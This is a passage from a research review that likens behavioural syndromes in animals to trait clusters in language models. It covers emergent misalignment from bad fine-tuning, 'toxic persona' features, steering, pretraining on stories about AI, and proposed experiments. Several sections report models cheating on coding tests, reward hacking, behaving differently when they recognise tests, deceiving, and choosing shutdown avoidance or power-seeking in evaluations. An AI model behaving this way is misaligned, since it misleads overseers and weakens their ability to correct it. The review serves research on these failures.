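The researchers then ran 53 tests that were not based on these conversations, covering deception, cheating, safety and health advice. The specially trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three.

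Some of those tests resemble the training conversations, so a version trained on health conversations alone is better evidence that good behavior spreads. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and was significantly worse on one. It scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, while the comparison model scored 0.136. However, its gain on a test of misalignment taken from Betley and colleagues was only 3.7 points and could be due to chance.

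Another control model was trained on the full set of conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. The reward for good traits therefore caused the gains, and exposure to the conversations was not enough.

Jagadeesh and colleagues consider several less interesting explanations. The specially trained model refused in 23.9 percent of its answers on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the other model, and refusing can be an easy way to score well. But among questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It might also have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. Of the 53 tests, 16 used data from real users, and it did better on 14 of those, by an average of 3.6 points. That implies an average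 gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gain with real users could be smaller because the model recognized some of the artificial tests, or because there was less bad behavior to correct.

The special training also raised scores on tests of ability, by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 on software engineering. The researchers present this as evidence that improving the model's behavior did not reduce its skill. But several of the character tests count factual accuracy as good behavior, so some of the apparent improvement in character could be an improvement in competence.

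They also tried to make the model worse again by fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. The table shows how much each score changed for a model before any of this reinforcement learning and for one with the special training.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model with special training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice (HealthBench) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Medical advice for clinicians (HealthBench Professional) | −0.30 | −0.21 |
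| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Training the first model on bad medical advice lowered its scores about as much outside medicine as within it, another replication of emergent misalignment. The second model's medical scores also fell, but its other scores fell much less. Training can thus change how closely behaviors are linked, as well as how good they are. But the first model had not had the usual reinforcement learning either, so enough reinforcement learning of any kind might have given the same protection.

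Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, used a much smaller model, Mistral-7B. They first made it helpful-only, after which more than 90 percent of its responses to a set of harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned copies on 1,000 examples each, half ordinary help and half safe responses to harmful requests. In the narrow versions, all the harmful requests concerned either harassment or illegal acts.

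Even the least successful model trained on a narrow range of requests had a harmful response rate about 56 percentage points lower than the original's across many kinds of request, including kinds the researchers had removed from its training. Training on the full range worked better. The improvement could have spread because the model simply learned to decline alarming requests, rather than because its character changed. In the researchers' example of a safe response, the assistant declines to help with a theft.

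Their other result is harder to explain in that way. Del Pinal and colleagues fine-tuned each copy of a model on safe responses that another model had written by following one of four statements of principle, based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics, or obedience to humans. They then asked each copy whether it would say things like "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules". Copies trained on consequentialist responses tended to agree with consequentialist statements, and those trained on duty-based responses with duty-based ones, even when all the harmful requests in training concerned harassment or crime. Copies trained on obedience matched their principles less well. If fine-tuning only moved a model along a line from bad to good, the choice of principles should not have made this difference. But these answers were self-reports, and models may not act on them.

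### Correlations between OpenAI's models

These experiments push a model hard in one direction, as a testosterone implant does to a junco, so they can't show whether ordinary differences between models cluster. To find out, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests of deception, cheating, flattery, factual accuracy and other alignment-related behavior. If models differed mainly in how good they were overall, those that did well on one test should have done well on most of the others.

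The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce (−0.019 to 0.029) but only about half the corrected average of 0.198 for animal behaviors. The real gap is probably larger, because the animal measurements are noisier and noise weakens correlations. The average for language models fell to 0.063 after the researchers removed the part of each score that tests of general ability could predict.

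Some correlations were stronger than the average: the combined score for the beneficial traits correlated at 0.85 with factual accuracy and 0.84 with a test of deception. But EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, two tests of cheating that are supposed to measure the same thing, were not strongly correlated. With 13 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so many of the individual figures are unreliable.

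The first principal component of the scores accounted for 28.2 percent of the variation, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 percent expected by chance. A component fitted to 32 of the tests predicted the remaining one better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.288, or 0.165 after removing general ability. This is modest evidence for a good-bad dimension, and the dimension leaves most of the variation unexplained. The models are successive products of one company, so they are more like relatives than independent members of a population.

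Good and bad behavior may spread widely in training experiments while released models show only loose trait clusters. These findings are compatible because released models differ for many reasons at once. For example, developers may have worked on reducing flattery in one model and improving factual accuracy in another.

### Six factors in 80 models

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) is the nearest equivalent of a syndrome study. An agent is a language model that does a task in steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Zhao, Gao and colleagues collected 345,667 records of agents at work from 21 public benchmarks. After filtering and sampling, they analyzed 27,803 records from 80 models on 12 kinds of task.

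The researchers used another language model to label what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing a command. They used the labels to calculate 211 measures, such as how often planning followed evaluation. Another 107 measures came from software that counts kinds of words in the agent's writing. They adjusted all the measures for the task and the software that ran the agent.

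To count as a trait, a measure had to be stable when the researchers split a model's runs on a task in half, consistent across tasks, and different enough between models. The last criterion is equivalent to repeatability. The researchers required a value of at least 0.10, and 79 measures passed. The highest value was 0.49, for how often a model wrote "we", and most were between 0.10 and 0.35. Repeatability in animal behavior averages 0.4 to 0.48, so we can usually learn less about a model from a single run than about an animal from a single test.

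Zhao and colleagues averaged each model's runs, about 350 per model, before looking for clusters. If a single run has a repeatability of 0.10, the average of 350 runs has a repeatability of about 0.97. The correlations they analyzed are therefore almost entirely among-individual correlations, if we treat each model as an individual. This is true of few animal studies. They then ran separate factor analyses on the measures of action and of language, and found two factors for action and four for language.

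| Factor | What a model with a high score does | Some high-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next step at almost every turn | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 |
| Deliberate | Analyzes each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, the Llama 3 models |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
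| Energetic | Narrates its checks cheerfully ("Great, I can see") | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 |

None of these factors measures boldness, or how good or bad a model is. A model with a low deliberate score acts with little analysis, which may look rash, but most of its commands could be harmless. Despite its name, the responsible factor measures a polite, collaborative way of writing, which a swindler may also use.

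We can't conclude that models lack such dimensions, because none of the measures recorded risk or harm. The sample included 893 runs from MALT, a dataset that includes agents undermining tests, but no measure recorded whether an agent had cheated.

The way Zhao and colleagues built their measures also helped produce the factors. Most of the measures behind the planful factor count planning in some way, such as its share of all steps or how often it followed reflection. These would be correlated in any set of agents, as two tests scored by swimming distance were in mosquitofish. The labels are also unreliable. In a check of 56 steps, the labeling model's agreement with a person was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

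The action factors nevertheless hardly changed when the researchers left out each kind of task in turn. The absolutist factor was less stable. Claude Opus 4.5 also appears twice in the list of models, once with a date in its name and once without. These are probably the same model, but their absolutist scores are 2.38 and −0.66, a difference of three standard deviations, which is another reason to doubt the factor. Their other five scores differ by 0.7 or less.

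Release dates may also link traits. Newer models are more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and much less "responsible" in this sense (−0.68). Because developers changed their training methods over time, the two traits would have a correlation of about −0.29 (0.42 × −0.68) even if nothing else connected them. Birth date had a similar effect in the small mammals whose boldness seemed to depend on metabolism.

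### Self-reports and behavior

Asking a model about its personality is easier than analyzing thousands of runs. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions, using a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which covers self-control and working toward goals.

The fine-tuned models gave more stable answers, and their self-reported traits formed a cluster. Higher self-regulation went with higher openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and with lower neuroticism, which mostly matches the pattern in people. In the pretrained models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably related to self-regulation. A model could produce this cluster without having five human-like traits, because a model that has learned to describe itself favorably will claim to be organized,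 kind, calm and self-controlled. The more favorably it describes itself, the higher it will rate itself on all of these.

Han and colleagues then gave 12 fine-tuned models five behavioral tasks adapted from psychology. One measured risk-taking by telling the model that some of 32 cards carried penalties and asking how many to turn over. The others measured social bias, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, whether it reported the same confidence when asked again, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagreed.

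Only about 24 percent of the associations between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 percent were in the direction that human research predicts, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82 percent of all associations were in the expected direction. GPT-4o reached 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, but neither was clearly better than chance.

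Similarly, instructing a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had little or no effect on how often it gave in to the user. This is a reason for caution about the ethical statements in Del Pinal and colleagues' study, although their models' responses to harmful requests did change.

Zhao and colleagues compared their six factors with self-reported Big Five scores. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and even energetic models did not describe themselves as more extraverted (0.07). Their p-values imply a sample of about 65 models, and at that size chance alone would give an average of about 0.10. In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behavior at around 0.30. Four of the factors had a matching trait, but none of those four correlations was significant. If the links were as strong in models as in people, at least one almost certainly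 would have been. The matches are loose, though, because behavior such as writing "Great" while checking a file is a poor measure of extraversion.

### What counts as an individual

Han and colleagues measured a different correlation from Zhao and colleagues, although their findings appear to agree. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models that describe themselves as extraverted behave more energetically than other models. Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model, using repeated runs with different instructions, degrees of randomness and random seeds, to test whether a model behaves differently when it describes itself differently. If each model is treated as an individual, this is a within-individual correlation.

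Their regression also controlled for average differences between instructions and between randomness settings. If the questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations, the remaining variation was mostly random differences between repeated runs. Chance variation that led a model to call itself cautious in one conversation would not make it turn over fewer cards in another. The 52 percent is therefore weaker evidence against stable traits than it seems.

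A persona could also be treated as the individual. In this invented example, three models each act out three personas, and a researcher scores each persona's flattery and lying from 0 to 10, averaging over many conversations.

| Model | Assistant: flattery, lying | Salesman: flattery, lying | Swindler: flattery, lying | Average: flattery, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 | 3, 7 |
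| B | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| C | 6, 2 | 7, 3 | 8, 4 | 7, 3 |

Within each model, the personas that flatter more also lie more, with a correlation of 1. Across the three models' averages, the correlation is −1, so models that flatter more lie less. Across all nine personas together, it is −0.6. Each figure is correct for its own population. Someone choosing between models needs the correlation across model averages, while someone worried that a flattering persona will also lie needs the correlation within a model.

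A single conversation could also be treated as the individual. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave bad answers 20 percent of the time, which could mean that the model is slightly bad in every conversation, or that it acts out a thoroughly bad persona in one conversation out of five. Researchers could test this by asking two unrelated questions in each of 1,000 conversations. About 40 conversations should contain two bad answers if bad answers occur independently, and about 200 if they come from a persona that lasts for the whole conversation. A bad first answer might also encourage a bad second one, because the model continues from the existing text, so the researchers would also need conversations in which they had written the first answer themselves.

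Differently fine-tuned copies of one model are probably the closest equivalent of animals in a population. They start out identical, like newborn Amazon mollies, and differ only in what happens to them later. Researchers could fine-tune about 85 copies on different ordinary data, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and test each copy's honesty, flattery and risk-taking in many separate conversations. They could then separately estimate how these traits correlate among copies and within each copy, as biologists do with fish.

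## What causes the clusters in language models

The obvious explanation for the trait clusters in language models is that people wrote about traits that go together and the models learned the pairings. If so, a model should already link the traits before anyone fine-tunes it on bad examples. Its links should resemble the ones people perceive, and training on different text should produce different traits.

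### Persona features

A language model turns each piece of text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers, a fixed pattern of raising some and lowering others, that corresponds to a topic or a tone. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the directions behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

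They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few directions, or features, from a very large stock. Theirs had 2.1 million features and learned from activations on GPT-4o's pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and searched for the relevant features in four steps:

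1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 prompts that might draw out bad behavior, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activations, which researchers call steering. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90 percent of answers coherent.
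4. They looked up the texts on which those ten were most active.

The feature with the strongest effect is the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering removed nearly all the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, but not all the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on bad legal advice. In a large sample of internet text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a scheming character in a story.

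Training on bad advice also weakens other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes one that is most active where an assistant's answer begins. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the fine-tuned models. But weakening such features in the original GPT-4o often produced little misalignment, so losing the usual assistant persona is apparently not enough to produce a malicious one.

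Nadaf (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026) tested more directly whether the link exists before the bad fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, process the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing them as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences in each of four unrelated subjects, and the four sets overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

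When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the model without any fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. Misalignment was also broader when the same number of bad examples covered four subjects instead of one, as we would expect if the model were learning what kind of character gives such answers.

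These experiments are good evidence that a bad fine-tune draws on something already in the model. Nadaf's, however, used a single model that had already been through assistant training, so the directions may not date from pretraining. A standard control also failed in this model. Copies fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 percent of cases, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for copies trained on the same code presented as teaching material. Wang and colleagues' features are more likely to date from pretraining, because their autoencoder was trained on the version of GPT-4o from before assistant training.

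### Tracing the features to documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tried to find what kind of text such features come from. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and chose 126 candidate features, 25 of which produced misalignment when used to steer a model. The strongest, in Google's Gemma 3, produced it in 62 percent of answers, compared with at most 35 percent from fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never produced misalignment.

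Since the companies do not publish their training data, the researchers ranked a million web documents from an open collection by how strongly each activated 23 of the features. The highest-ranked documents included fan pages about villains, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse, and political opinion posts. Features related to sarcasm were active on mocking text about almost any subject.

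This ranking does not show that the models learned the features from those documents, because a feature that represents villains will be active on text about villains wherever the model learned it. Vetter and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, after turning them into answers to suitable questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58 percent, and in that case 32 percent of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that another language model wrote on the same themes gave a rate of up to 10.42 percent, with under 10 percent of answers incoherent. With the same model and settings, new questions and answers based on random documents gave 3.96 percent, so the themes accounted for more than half of the effect.

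Human text could still be the source, despite the failure of the human documents. A novel about a poisoner shows what poisoners are like without implying that the assistant is one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a model learns the villain character in pretraining and that fine-tuning then attaches it to the assistant's role, which short, tidy question-and-answer pairs may do efficiently. They acknowledge that something peculiar to machine-written text could also explain the result. To test this, researchers would need question-and-answer pairs written by people.

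### Changing the pretraining text

Changing the text and training a model from scratch is more informative. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including fiction about evil machines. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent machine-written documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

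The researchers then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between a good and a bad action. The situations involved behaviors such as deception, flattery, seeking power and avoiding shutdown. The questions came in two sets, and the added documents covered the situations in only one of them.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
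|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about a kind of character can change how a model behaves when it acts as that character. The effect survived later training as an assistant. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model pretrained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after the same assistant training, so pretraining text doesn't always move a model's behavior toward the examples it contains.

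This is the best evidence that pretraining text causes traits, but weaker evidence that it causes *clusters*. The good documents showed AI systems both being honest and accepting shutdown, so the model could have learned each trait separately. To test for a link, researchers would have to add documents about honesty alone and see whether the model also became more willing to accept shutdown.

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on 11 combinations of sources, such as legal, medical or literary writing, and gave each version a Big Five questionnaire. They report that text with more commands made models more extraverted. However, legal and literary texts differ in many ways besides the number of commands. The scores are also self-reports, which poorly predicted models' behavior in the experiments described earlier.

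### Trait directions and human ratings

If models learn which traits go together from people's descriptions, the links between traits inside the models should match the links people perceive. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (September 2026) compared the models' links with people's for 385 pairs of opposites, such as warm and cold.

The human data are about 77 million ratings of fictional characters from an online quiz. Two traits count as linked in these data if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other. To measure links in a language model, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct act out characters from both ends of each trait's scale in the same situations. They used the average difference in activations between the two ends as the trait's direction, and counted two traits as linked if their directions were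 similar.

Across all 73,920 pairs of traits, the links in the model correlated with those in the human ratings at 0.77. The correlation was still 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs that people treat as near-synonyms. Most traits had links much like the human ones, with a median correlation of 0.80, but some had links unrelated to the human ones.

| Trait | Agreement between model and human links |
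|---|---|
| Empath or psychopath | 0.92 |
| Mad or glad | 0.92 |
| Bitter or sweet | 0.92 |
| Coke or Pepsi | 0.10 |
| Insider or outsider | 0.01 |
| Aloof or obsessed | −0.02 |
| Androgynous or gendered | −0.04 |

The best-matched traits show clearly in how a person treats others or in their mood. For many of the worst-matched traits, people rate most characters near the middle, so the human ratings contain little variation for the model to match.

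Part of the agreement may come from the method. To obtain the direction for cunning, the researchers told the model to act as characters such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, whom the quiz-takers had rated as very cunning. If people also rate those characters as cruel, the direction for cunning will include some cruelty. When the prompts named no characters, agreement fell from 0.775 to 0.635 on the 220 traits for which both methods worked. That is still substantial, but without a named character the model often would not act out harmful traits, so many of the traits most relevant to misalignment are missing from this check.

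The ratings also measure people's impressions of fictional characters. As in the summer camp research, such ratings may follow the meanings of words more closely than anyone's behavior, so a model that agrees with them may have learned only how people imagine characters. When the researchers applied the directions to characters' own lines, the model's profile of a character often reflected how that character talks. Little John's blunt speech made him look cold, although people rate him as a warm companion.

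Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model uses these links when it acts. The looser correlations across released models suggest that a model can represent a tight cluster without showing it in its default behavior.

### The rival account: characters that blur together

The explanation so far is that a bad fine-tune moves the assistant toward a villain the model already represents. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. They call this damage persona-model collapse.

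Researchers compared four models with copies fine-tuned on insecure code and copies fine-tuned on secure code. Each model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flowers, and answered 30 questions about morality ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers, compared with 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tuning also made each character's answers to the same question less consistent. The researchers' measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 percent after insecure code and 60 percent after secure code, so most of that loss comes from fine-tuning in general.

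The models hadn't simply become less capable. Their scores on a broad knowledge test did not fall detectably, and GPT-4o could still look up numbers in a table without error. In one of the Qwen models, the activations for 1,000 characters also varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The difference was about 7 percentage points in the last layer but only half a point averaged across all layers. The effect is small and comes from one training run.

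They also found that most models fine-tuned on insecure code gave high ratings to nearly everything, including care and fairness. A switch to a villain does not easily explain this, because the original models gave care and fairness low ratings when they played toxic characters.

If characters do blur together, they would differ along fewer directions, and traits that used to vary separately would have to vary together. This could produce a trait cluster that comes partly from damage to the model and need not be present in the human text.

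Costa and Vicente accept that both changes can happen at once, and other results suggest that they do. Steering reduced misalignment to a few percent in some of Vetter and colleagues' models but did not make their answers more coherent, so it may have removed the villainous character without repairing the damage. But OpenAI needed only 120 examples of secure code to reduce a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment to zero. This quick recovery fits a change of character better than the loss of an ability, although OpenAI did not check whether the model could still play many characters.

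To tell the accounts apart, Costa and Vicente propose fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. If the assistant still becomes broadly malicious, a switch of character is enough to explain it. If the misalignment disappears, collapse is probably part of the cause, although the extra training might also have kept the assistant good more directly. Researchers could also steer a misaligned model away from the toxic persona and then repeat the 100-character test. If a switch of character is the only cause, both the assistant's behavior and the range of characters should return to normal.

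### Comparing the causes with genetic ones

A shared direction in a model resembles a pleiotropic gene, which affects several traits, because a single change in the activations can alter the model's advice, opinions and plans. Traits that writers often give to the same characters resemble gene variants in linkage disequilibrium, because they often occur together but may otherwise be unrelated.

When traits often occur together in the training text, a language model can come to represent them with a shared direction within one training run. If villains in books are usually cruel, dishonest and hungry for power, a model can predict text about them more efficiently with one direction for villains than with three unrelated ones. Evolution can also turn a favored combination of traits into a shared mechanism, but this takes many generations.

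Developers could adapt the breeding test for pleiotropy by fine-tuning a model on examples that combine traits that don't usually occur together, such as careless code and scrupulous honesty about the code's faults. If the model learns this combination as easily as the usual one, the traits have separate internal causes. If it learns more slowly or keeps reverting to the usual combination, they probably share a cause.

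Experiments from 2026 had conflicting results on how easily a shared cause can be broken, so blocking a shared direction is not a reliable remedy for broad misalignment. In Nadaf's experiment, blocking the shared directions prevented broad misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, as we would expect if both have the same cause. Editing the finished model was less successful, and in the clearest case about 97 percent of what Nadaf had removed formed again. In another experiment with Qwen models, steering away from a persona direction during training on bad medical advice raised broad misalignment from about 24 to 50 percent.

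A small proof-of-concept project had more success by training the model to resist the link. The researcher fine-tuned an adapter, an add-on to the model, on bad medical advice and froze it. The researcher then trained the underlying model to behave normally on other subjects with the adapter attached, and repeated this five times with new adapters. The table shows how often new adapters produced bad answers after this training.

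| Bad advice in the new adapter | Bad answers on other subjects | Bad answers on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Financial | 50.9% → 26% | 90.3% → 91.9% |
| Extreme sports | 21.5% → 8.9% | 89.5% → 90.8% |

The link weakened by roughly half or more, while the narrow behavior hardly changed for financial and sports advice. This would not happen under strict pleiotropy.

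The same researcher used a similar method to link misalignment to a preference for owls, a connection found in neither biology nor literature. After this training, adapters fine-tuned on bad financial advice made the model name the owl as its favorite animal about 92 percent of the time. The rates were 64 percent with bad medical advice and 74 percent with bad sports advice, so the preference had become attached to misalignment in general. Training can evidently link unrelated traits, which makes it less likely that every cluster in a finished model reflects human text.

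No one has yet removed a single pairing of traits from pretraining text and measured the result, so we can't say for certain whether co-occurrence is easier to undo than a shared direction. Tice and colleagues greatly changed their models' behavior by adding 1 percent of new text, which suggests that associations are fairly easy to change while a model is still learning them. Adding the text only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Once a model has built a shared direction, the evidence so far suggests that weakening the link by half takes repeated training.

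Reproduction breaks up linkage disequilibrium in animals, but models don't reproduce, so nothing similar breaks up their associations between one version and the next. An association in text can last as long as developers keep training on the same books and websites.

The comparison with animals also fails in other ways. A model has no chemical that acts on dozens of tissues, though a direction in its activations is a close equivalent. It never goes hungry, so it has no need that could make it both bold and aggressive. Predators do not remove models with mismatched traits, and a model has no future offspring to lose by taking a risk. Developers do select among versions of their models, but for usefulness and safety, and they can change a model directly instead of waiting for a better one to appear. A model can also learn a link between traits from a sentence that asserts it, even a false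 one, whereas genes contain no descriptions of the traits they affect.

### An experiment to separate text from other causes

The best test would use pairs of traits that are linked differently in animals than in text. Researchers would train a model on one trait from each pair and measure the other. Two candidate pairs come from animals described earlier.

| Trait trained | Trait measured | In animals | In ordinary text | Expected result if text is the cause |
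|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to attack | Sticking to a routine that no longer works | Linked in mice bred for fast attack | Probably seldom linked | No change |
| Stinginess | Failing to protect others | Almost unrelated in the Yerkes chimpanzees (−0.02) | Probably often linked, through misers and villains | Protects less |

The entries for ordinary text are guesses. Before training anything, researchers would need to sample passages and count how often the same character shows both traits. They should count acts instead of rating characters from memory. They would also want perhaps 20 pairs of each kind, since any one pair could be unusual.

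The tests should record what the model does. In a simple strategy game, readiness to attack could be measured by how soon the model attacks a player who has not harmed it. To measure reliance on routines, researchers could let the model learn which of several tools works, change which one works without warning, and count how many times it tries the old one. Stinginess could be measured by how many points the model keeps when it could share them, and protectiveness by whether it warns another player of a danger. Giving the warning must not lose the model points, or the last two measures would overlap.

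A language model asked to write fine-tuning examples about stingy characters may make the characters callous too, in which case the examples themselves would link the two traits. People should check the examples or write them.

If a model trained to attack quickly also becomes rigid, that would count against the text explanation. The model may still have learned about coping styles from scientific papers. A more interesting possibility is that any system that acts quickly spends less time noticing change, so the link would arise in mice and models for the same reason.

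Training a model from scratch could rule out the papers as a cause. *LECAT* (2026) describes a suitable method. Its researchers trained a small model on about two million samples based on simple stories, adding invented groups with invented features, such as "valins", who are poor. To study trait clusters, researchers could write three versions of such a collection. Brave characters would usually be tidy in the first and usually untidy in the second, and the two traits would be unrelated in the third. They would train a model on each version, fine-tune all three models on bravery alone, and then test them for tidiness. If text causes the cluster, tidiness should rise in the first model, fall in the second and stay the same in the third. Because the stories differ only in this pairing, that result would be hard to explain any other way.

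### Agents that learn without human text

Some artificial agents learn only by trial and error, without training on text, so any trait clusters they develop can't come from human descriptions. The closest existing control is *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025), which compared mice with reinforcement-learning agents in a maze where a predator hunted them. The mice assessed the danger and avoided it. The agents readily risked "death" to reach the goal slightly more efficiently, until the researchers added two mechanisms that encouraged caution.

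The agents' recklessness fits Wolf and colleagues' argument that animals with less to lose should take more risks. An agent that dies loses only what the designers' scoring takes away. Mice are cautious because of evolution and experience, and language models may pick up something similar from human writing about danger. These agents had neither source of caution.

The comparison concerns average behavior, so it doesn't show whether bolder agents also explored more. To find out, researchers could train about 85 agents from different random starting points in a world with predators, rivals and unexplored areas, and test each one many times. If the agents' long-run averages for risk-taking, fighting and exploration were correlated, that would show that these traits can cluster without genes or text. The correlations could still depend on how the agents were rewarded, so the researchers would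 have to repeat the experiment with different rewards for food, safety and winning fights.
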